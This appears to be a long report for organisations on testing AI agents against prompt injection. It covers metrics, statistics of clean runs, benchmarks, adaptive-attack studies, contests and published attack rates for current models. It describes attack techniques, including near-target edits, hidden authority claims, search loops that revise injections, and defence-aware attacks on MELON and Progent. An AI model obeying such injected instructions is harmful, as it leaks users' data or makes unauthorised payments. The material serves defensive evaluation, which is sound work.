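Suppose the mail assistant completes 36 of 40 legitimate tasks when nobody is attacking. In 300 runs with an attack, it completes the user's task 240 times and does what the attacker wants 6 times. Its utility is 90%, its utility under attack 80% and its attack success rate 2%.

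Published figures for utility under attack aren't always comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed only if the attack had no side effects. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, count it as completed whenever the user's request was fulfilled. For example, a good summary that leaks a contract figure counts as completed only under the second definition.

A defense that lowers the attack success rate can also make an agent less useful. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) added an injection detector to an agent built on GPT-4o. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 58% to 8%, but utility fell from 83% to 41% without attacks and from 50% to 21% under attack. The unprotected agent was therefore more useful under attack than the protected agent was without attacks.

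The legitimate tasks should therefore include some that require the tool to act on what it reads. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a password change required a code from the user's inbox. An ordinary model fetched the code and finished the job. A model with extra training against injection stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to complete the task without help. A test of only summaries and searches would not have detected this failure.

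Crashes and garbled answers also lower the attack success rate without making the tool safer. If 40 of 100 attack runs break down and 12 of the other 60 succeed, the rate is 12% of all runs but 20% of valid ones. Zhan and colleagues define both rates and use the one for valid runs in their main results. A firm should look at both, because the rate for all runs may rise if the vendor fixes the crashes.

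### How many runs are enough

Suppose an attack has the same chance, *p*, of success in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no successes in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 runs:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
          p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. It is almost 10% after 30 clean runs and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the attack succeeds once in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

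Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

Each case needs several runs because responses vary, but 30 cases run ten times each are not 300 independent cases. If one in twenty attack cases always works against a tool and the others never do, the true rate across cases is 5%. A tester who picks 30 cases at random has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of picking none that work. If that happens, running each case nine more times gives the same result, and the tester reports no successes in 300 runs and an upper bound of 1%, a fifth of the true rate. With 300 different cases, the chance of missing every working one would be about one in five million.

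Real cases are rarely so clear-cut, and statisticians have a correction for the ones in between. If each case has *m* runs and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then:

```
effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

With ten runs per case and a *ρ* of 0.5, 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent runs, and a clean result leaves a bound of about 5%. A tester who has seen no successes cannot estimate *ρ* from the results. The cautious choice is to count cases instead of runs, in which case 30 clean cases leave a bound of 9.5%, however often each one ran. With a budget of 300 runs, testing 100 cases three times each is usually better than testing 30 cases ten times each.

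In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions and misestimate uncertainty. It recommends mixed models, a type of regression that can separate differences between test items from other variation, and tried them on results from 22 language models. A firm with a few dozen cases can do without mixed models if it reports both the share of runs that succeeded and the share of cases that succeeded at least once.

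Even different cases can be closely related. AgentDojo's original 629 cases came from only 27 attack goals, so a tool that happens to resist one goal will pass many cases at once. More seriously, all these bounds rely on the tester's cases being a random sample of the attacks that the tool will face, but real attacks aren't random because attackers repeat what works.

### Setting the pass mark and running the test again

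The firm should write down its pass marks before the first run, because a project team that has already seen 3% of attacks succeed is likely to decide that 5% is acceptable. Each type of result should have its own mark. For the mail assistant, the firm might require no leaked markers and no unauthorised messages in any run, tolerate a few slanted summaries, and insist on a utility of at least 85%. A single leaked contract figure would then fail the tool, because it proves that data can leak by that route, which an average over 300 runs would obscure.

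A failed test often leads to changes, such as giving the tool's account fewer permissions or making an approval step stricter. The tool may then pass the old cases only because the changes were made to fix them. The second test is fairer if it includes cases that the people making the changes haven't seen.

The firm also has to repeat the test after any change of model, system prompt or connector. A small sample of the old cases is not enough after a change of model, as the results of Sakib and colleagues show. A firm that moved from GPT-4.1 to Gemini-3-Flash would have seen attacks through tool outputs become much rarer, while attacks through tool descriptions became about eleven times as frequent. Vendors don't always announce such changes, so it is also worth running a short set of cases on a schedule. The same records make it easier to check a vendor's fix later.

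### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Public benchmarks can save a firm some of this work. They come with their own simulated mailboxes and tools, so they are useful for comparing models before the firm builds an agent, but they can't test a finished product with the firm's own connectors.

InjecAgent, from March 2024, is the simpler of the two best-known benchmarks. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attack goals to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts when a tool returns the hostile text, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool. Against an agent built on GPT-4, 24% of the attacks succeeded. When a standard phrase demanding obedience came before the instruction, the rate rose to 47%. The same phrase lowered Claude-2's rate from 11% to 3%, possibly because it made the attack more obvious, so a tester should include attacks both with and without such a phrase. InjecAgent can't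 measure utility, because the agent never carries out the user's whole task.

AgentDojo appeared three months later and filled this gap. Its agents work through whole tasks in simulated applications, and the first version had 97 user tasks and 74 tools. Without an attack, the best models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models seemed safer because they often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried.

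Both benchmarks are now too easy to show much about a defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious instructions from everything the agent's tools returned. This simple filter reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, with a utility of 74%. They took this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were weak. They also found bugs and faulty scoring in the popular benchmarks. In Agent Security Bench, for example, any use of an "attack" tool counts as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that existing defences already do well on two older benchmarks of general text tasks.

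The software for these tests is free. AgentDojo is open source, and so is *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an extended version that the US agency NIST published in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect Evals, a collection whose version of *AgentDojo* runs the benchmark on a chosen model with a single command once it is installed. A high attack success rate on any of them is a good reason to choose another model, though a low rate is weak evidence of safety. Standards for such evaluations are at an early stage. NIST sought comments on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026.

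### Small changes and long documents

Many older test attacks ask for something unrelated to the user's task. Gong and colleagues wanted to know whether models that reject these attacks would also reject a small, harmful change to the task itself. They call this kind of attack near-target injection. In one of their examples, a user asks for a recurring payment of 50 to a certain account. The older kind of attack tries to change the user's password, while the near-target versions keep the payment but change its date by a day or raise it to 51.

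To build the NTBench benchmark, researchers took a correct answer to each task and had a language model propose wrong or harmful versions, along with instructions to bring them about. They filtered out changes that did no damage, such as paraphrases. Three experts then audited 600 of the remaining versions, and a majority of the experts confirmed between 87% and 98% as real errors or harms, depending on the type. The researchers tested seven models with three attacks per task, none tailored to the model, and counted an attack as successful only if the same error did not occur without it.

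At least one of the three unrelated attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, on 3.2% of text tasks such as answering questions and summarising. For near-target attacks, the rate was 36.7% when the goal was an incorrect answer and 18.4% when it was a harmful one. The other six models were also more vulnerable to near-target attacks, and across all seven, the rate for incorrect answers was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than for unrelated attacks.

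The imperfect judge and the few invalid targets can't explain gaps of this size. The comparison is less direct for agents that use tools, because Gong and colleagues counted a near-target attack as successful when the agent made the wrong tool call, while most of the older attacks had to change the simulated accounts or files to count. Some of the errors are trivial, such as an extra 1 on a payment, but the same kind of change could replace a supplier's account number. A tester should compare every recipient, amount and date with the user's request, because checking only for payments that nobody asked for would miss these attacks.

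Liu and colleagues studied prompt injection in long documents. In LongPIBench, a model reviews a scientific paper, screens a CV, reviews a code change or summarises an email thread, and the documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker tries to get the paper a high rating, the candidate a place on the shortlist, the code change an approval, or a link into the email summary. Each task has 100 synthetic documents as well as a set of real ones.

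In the main result, attacks on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded 0% of the time on AgentDojo and 1% on InjecAgent, but 78% on LongPIBench. Text length probably explains only part of the gap. Liu and colleagues present the figures as a comparison under one attack, but the 78% matches their average result for a stronger attack, in which the hidden text claims to come from someone in authority. Still, they report that the original attack succeeded 100% of the time on synthetic papers, so the weakness is real. They also say the older benchmarks have at most a few hundred tokens of text, but some AgentDojo tasks contain up to 7,000.

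The detectors did no better. On the synthetic papers, three of the nine flagged every clean paper as an attack, and two others missed every attack. The three that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on a test without clean documents.

With 100 documents per task, the 95% margin of error can be as large as 9.6 percentage points, so Liu and colleagues are right not to draw conclusions from small differences. Their test covers single answers about one document, without tools, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave over many steps. In most of their tests, attack text worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front, so a tester of the mail assistant has reason to hide some attacks deep in a 40-page contract.

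### The January 2025 hijacking study

An older government study shows how much a score can depend on who writes the attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results published in January 2025, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The study used AgentDojo to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on that benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

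The team then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a firm's set-up.

The model and its instructions were the same in both measurements. The 11% fairly measured resistance to attacks that were already public, but it was a very poor predictor of what a determined team could do. Any test with a fixed list of attacks has this weakness, including one that a firm writes for itself, so experiments with adaptive attackers are stronger evidence.

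CAISI also examined five attack goals separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between goals. Getting the agent to download and run a hostile program was among the most damaging goals, and it often succeeded. Mass theft of files succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason.

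When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 failures in a row would have had a probability of less than one in a billion, and the average would have been close to 100%. Evidently some attacks succeeded within a few attempts and others failed all 25 times. A firm that tries each attack once will miss some that would succeed later, but if it spends hundreds of attempts on a few attacks that keep failing, it will learn little about the rest.

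A test copy also lacks most of the conditions of daily use. Its mailboxes are small and tidy, and its testers know that an attack is coming, so they read approval requests more carefully than an employee with 60 unread messages would. Testing also doesn't measure how often anyone will attack the firm. For a harm that the firm could not tolerate even once, such as the leak of a merger plan, no realistic number of clean runs is enough, so the firm should keep files that could cause such a harm out of the assistant's reach.

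## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

People who write a fixed list of attacks don't see how a particular tool will respond. But a real attacker can send an email, notice that nothing happened, change the wording and send another. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for an attacking model that revised its emails. Other teams have found similar gaps in systems with dedicated defences.

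### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, most of which had let through almost nothing in their designers' own tests. Two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks. The ten against prompt injection work in four ways:

- Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell instructions from data, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
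- StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors that screen text for injections.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the best texts. In the search method, a language model wrote new versions after seeing earlier attempts and their results, and a second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 so that the search could distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The search could make up to 800 attempts per case. Another method, reinforcement learning, also used the scores to retrain the attacking model. A third method used the target's internal calculations, but the researchers found it unreliable and tried it on only one jailbreak defence.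 The fourth method was a contest for human attackers.

The table gives results for the search on 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. The "fixed" columns show the success rate of one of the benchmark's standard attacks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Utility with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
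| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in all eight rows, even with no added defence, so a firm that used only this attack would have recorded a perfect score each time. Part of the rise in successful attacks under search comes from making more attempts, but the search rarely needed all the attempts it was allowed. When it succeeded, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 46 for Gemini and between 38 and 110 for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

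Training did not help much either. The search succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, and reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case. PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks as before. Nasr and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt gave no protection. The Gemini results fit this, but with GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting coincided with a fall in the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs, so this is at most a hint that spotlighting helps some models.

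The MELON test also shows that an attacker gains from knowing how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from hostile text, and MELON raises an alarm. On an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no description of how MELON works. When the researchers gave it one, it soon wrote texts that contained one instruction for the user's task and a different one for a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

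More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each combination but the search had a single run. The best individual succeeded on 75%.

### LLMail-Inject

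*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built around a simulated mail assistant much like the one in this report's first section. Each participant wrote an email to the assistant's user. To succeed, the email had to come up when the assistant searched the mailbox, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In one of the four scenarios, the message the assistant sent also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

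Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked, and after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded. They didn't see the system prompt or the assistant's answer. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 attempts succeeded completely. Evading the defence made an attack less effective. The assistant called the mail tool for about 19% of the emails that a defence detected, but for only 4% of those that got through. Despite the low success rate per attempt, 60% of the teams that tried the profit-forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini eventually beat Microsoft's text classifier. The figure was 32% for a defence that used a language model to judge whether each email contained an injection, and 17% for all the defences together.

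Successful teams made an average of 89 attempts against the classifier before their first success, and 506 against the language-model judge. The spread was larger than the averages, so some teams succeeded much sooner. The averages leave out the teams that gave up.

Between the phases, the organisers did roughly what a vendor does after someone reports an attack. They updated the classifier, improved the judge, removed special characters from the input and blocked the first phase's attacks along with close paraphrases. In the second phase, nobody got past all the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging evidence for layered repairs, but the organisers made the changes together, so they can't tell which ones helped.

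The classifier's results are less encouraging. The old version caught 60% of the working attacks from the first phase and 42% of those from the second. The updated version caught 68% and 49%. The update improved detection of the new attacks, but the change in the attackers' methods lowered each version's detection rate by about three times as much. A vendor that tested its update only on the old attacks would have reported an improvement from 60% to 68%.

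Attacks from the contest also worked on models the contestants had not targeted. GPT-5 had followed at most 0.2% of the injections in earlier agent benchmarks, but it followed 22.8% of those from the contest. A fixed list of test attacks is therefore more useful if people wrote it while trying to beat real defences. But it becomes less useful with newer models. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model write 500 new attacks using the contest's techniques, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The attacks were not revised after they failed.

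### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a broader contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several model providers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, including at least one against every model in every scenario where it was tested.

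Some of the goals were jailbreaks, such as getting an agent to write malicious code, so the total doesn't measure prompt injection alone. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Both rates are higher than the roughly 3% success rate across all attempts, probably because one session could contain many attempts. A buyer who compares two contests needs to check the denominator of each success rate, such as sessions or attempts.

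*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that covered only indirect injection and set a harder condition. An attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

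Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. One participant's attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

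Gray Swan has repeated the contest often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the largest round offered $300,000 in prizes, targeted the software of agents in production use, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that skilled participants in the first contest, in 2024, could usually break the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them.

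### Automated search with a small budget

A vendor can't hold a public contest after every patch, so researchers have tried to automate the attackers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a search that an outsider with modest resources could run. It works without access to the model's internals or information about which defence is present, using only how often each attempt succeeds. In each round, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they may have failed and writes one new text. The software tests this text with several user requests that would lead the agent to read it, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

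Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero, but attacks from the search got past four of them. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's actions through software outside the model. PIGuard, one of the four, stopped all the fixed attacks but only 72% of the attacks from the search.

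PIGuard did worse in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, where between 49% and 71% of attacks succeeded. Their search had a large budget and access to the detector's confidence score. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from the gap exactly how much these advantages helped. But the weaker search still succeeded often enough that no firm could treat PIGuard's perfect score as a sign of safety.

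Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user relied on the content to specify the action. "Do whatever this email asks" is riskier than "pay this invoice", and a request that also names the amount and the account is more precise still. A test should include some vague requests, because employees will make them.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) took another approach and trained a small model to attack, rewarding it whenever one of its texts got past a defence. Successes against a strong defence are rare, so they gave each one extra weight and pushed the model to keep trying different texts. The model trained on only 100 examples of one kind of task, but its attacks also worked on others. None of the eight defences tested both resisted the attacks and kept the protected model useful.

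A tool that finds many successful attacks may still find only a few weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment from *PIPETTE* (2026) that compared PISmith with an older tool. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and the older tool on 33%. The researchers then retrained copies of the target model on each tool's successful attacks. New attacks succeeded on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, but on at most 11 of 40 against the copy trained on the older tool's attacks.

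Forty tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to the tools rewording the same few tricks. When the researchers rewarded the attacking tool for finding new techniques, and also trained the agent to check each action against the user's request, even attackers with about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. A vendor's claim to have tested a product against thousands of successful attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also says how many techniques those attacks used.

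### Safeguards outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen cases. Other safeguards outside the model are more open to attack. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what settings. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and may relax them after seeing what the agent has read, so an attacker can try to mislead that model.

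Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested an attack adapted to the defence Progent. Their injected text presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. They used an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and ran the test three times. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent.

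The result favours Progent, but the adaptive part of the test was weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one template with the defence in mind and didn't revise it after failures. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks would succeed at least 4.2% of the time, so the lower figure mainly shows that the new template was less persuasive. The researchers also suspect that its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. No attacks succeeded on the office tasks even without Progent, which lowers all three averages. On the other two sets of tasks, the standard attack succeeded about 39% of the time without Progent and 6% with it. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, bases its security products on this kind of safeguard.

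AutoDojo provides better evidence for Progent, because its search did revise the attacks and still made little progress on GPT-4o-mini. Together, the two studies make it likely that limits on actions are harder to beat than detectors, though neither tested an attack that uses only the actions the rules allow.

In the LaunchSafe test, the protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

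### How strong a real attacker is

These experiments may give attackers advantages they would lack in practice. In Gray Swan's contest on indirect injection, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contest's success rates as an upper limit for attacks limited to a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

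Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect. The defences in LLMail-Inject flagged about half of the emails that reached them. At that rate, an attacker who needed 89 attempts would set off dozens of alarms. A firm that limits messages from unknown senders and investigates clusters of alarms could block the attacker long before the 89th attempt. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their attacks beat every detector they tried.

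They answer the wider objection by saying that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence doesn't offer real security if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether a defence works at all, but a firm also has to decide how much to spend on a given risk, which depends partly on the attacker's costs.

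Rate limits help less when the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can subscribe to a widely sold assistant, make hundreds of attempts on a private copy and send the victim only the text that worked, without ever reaching the victim's limits. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacker may not need to practise on the same model either. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models, but attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models almost never worked on Opus.

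Rate limits are therefore more useful when an outsider can't easily copy the tool because it has private instructions, unusual connectors and strict permissions. They also help against an attacker who has to learn the firm's file names or approval rules by trial and error. A firm that uses a standard assistant with default settings should assume that attackers can practise as much as they like.

### A test that an organisation can afford

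Most firms can't hire hundreds of attackers, but one skilled tester with a fixed number of attempts can still learn much more than a static test would show. The searches by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so 100 attempts per attack goal is a reasonable limit, or at most 1,000 runs for ten goals. The firm should set the limit before the test starts. Otherwise a project team may stop after a few failed attacks and report that the tool is safe.

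The tester should know the defence. The firm can provide the vendor's documentation, the system prompt and the filter's alarms, and let the tester see which step stopped each attempt. This partly makes up for the extra time and people that a real attacker may have. The tester begins with the best static attacks and revises them. Otherwise, the adaptive test can turn out weaker than the static one, as it did for Progent.

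Automated tools can do part of this work. *AutoPI* (2026) describes one that attacks each combination of user task and attack goal separately and, by default, stops at the first success. That is enough to decide whether to reject the AI tool being tested. A tester who wants to help the vendor repair it should keep attacking until the testing budget runs out, because a repair for the first successful technique may leave others open.

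The report should give the share of goals reached after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite such figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker's success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. A buyer who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker. The report should also list goals that the tester never reached as "not reached in 100 attempts". If it gave only the average number of attempts before success, it would leave out the hardest goals and make the tool look easier to attack than it is.

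Repeating the test with the same budget after a vendor's patch shows what the patch achieved. Suppose the tester could reach the following numbers of goals out of ten:

| | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| After the patch, original attacks only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the patch, revised attacks | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The patch made attacks slower to find but blocked only one of the seven attack goals. The middle row alone would wrongly suggest that the vendor had solved the problem. The delay helps somewhat if the firm watches for repeated attempts and the attacker can't practise elsewhere. For the other six goals, the firm still has to limit what the tool can reach or do.

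## Published attack rates for current models and products

A firm choosing between several AI tools can't run 1,000 attacks on each, so it usually starts with published scores. Developers publish many of these in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model, and security companies publish others. Scores for the same model can differ widely. Published success rates for indirect injection against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, include 0.21% and 8.5%.

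### OpenAI's two tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both figures. The lower one comes from OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, averaged over single attempts, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI's description of this test doesn't mention whether the safeguards around the model were on.

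OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, so Astra should do well when GPT-Red tests it, and the score is weaker evidence about attackers that use other methods. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacker that was not used in the training, but it describes no such precaution for the injection tests.

The higher figure, 8.5%, comes from Gray Swan, the company behind the contests in the previous section. It ran 1,810 attacks, selected from its contests in early 2026, against Astra with safeguards on. The agents wrote code, used tools or operated a computer, and the attackers' goals included stealing data, destroying it and making payments. The figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the attack goals. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was 27.0%. Contestants had written these attacks months before Astra came out, so the test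 measures how well Astra resists a good fixed list. A team that revised its attacks against Astra could well succeed more often.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which none of these figures cover. Even models with the same version number can differ a lot. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's test, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), so attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. If a vendor says only that a product "runs on GPT-6", a buyer can't tell which rate applies.

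### Anthropic and Google

The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November 2026 model, has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long review, lists it among its topics. A buyer of a tool built on Fable 5.2 should start with that section, using results for older Claude models as a guide to what to look for.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated its prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical desktop with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor whose product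 operates a desktop could accurately quote the model's 0% rate even though it comes from the coding environment.

Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test used only 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected just three of them, too few to tell us much about how well they would work elsewhere.

The denominator matters even more for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, there were an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 56% of them (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰). But if all the successes came from a few very weak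 scenarios, the attacks would have failed in all the others. A buyer needs to know the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Comparisons without figures are harder to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states in its summary that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. It also warns there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. A buyer has to find out which instructions these are and whether anyone outside the firm could supply them.

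*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models against indirect injection, but it was published long before Gemini 4. According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, Gemini 4 Argon has been generally available to developers since 13 October 2026 and comes with added real-time screening. A buyer who sees a score for Argon should ask whether the attacks had to pass this screening. PromptArmor, a security company, has published attack rates for Argon and another Gemini 4 model, Carbon.

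### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark compares 22 models on office work. The company took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, and used an automated process to add attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

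PromptArmor describes its verification as deterministic, which normally means that ordinary code, rather than a second language model, decides whether an attack succeeded. An attack that only makes a tool's investment advice slightly worse would be hard to score this way.

These are some of the results, with PromptArmor's 95% margins of error:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
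|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

All 22 published percentages match whole numbers out of 210, so there were probably 210 results per model. Carbon would then have had 5 successful attacks against it and Argon 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Astra and Fable 5.2 are also too close to rank. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is more reliable because their margins of error don't overlap.

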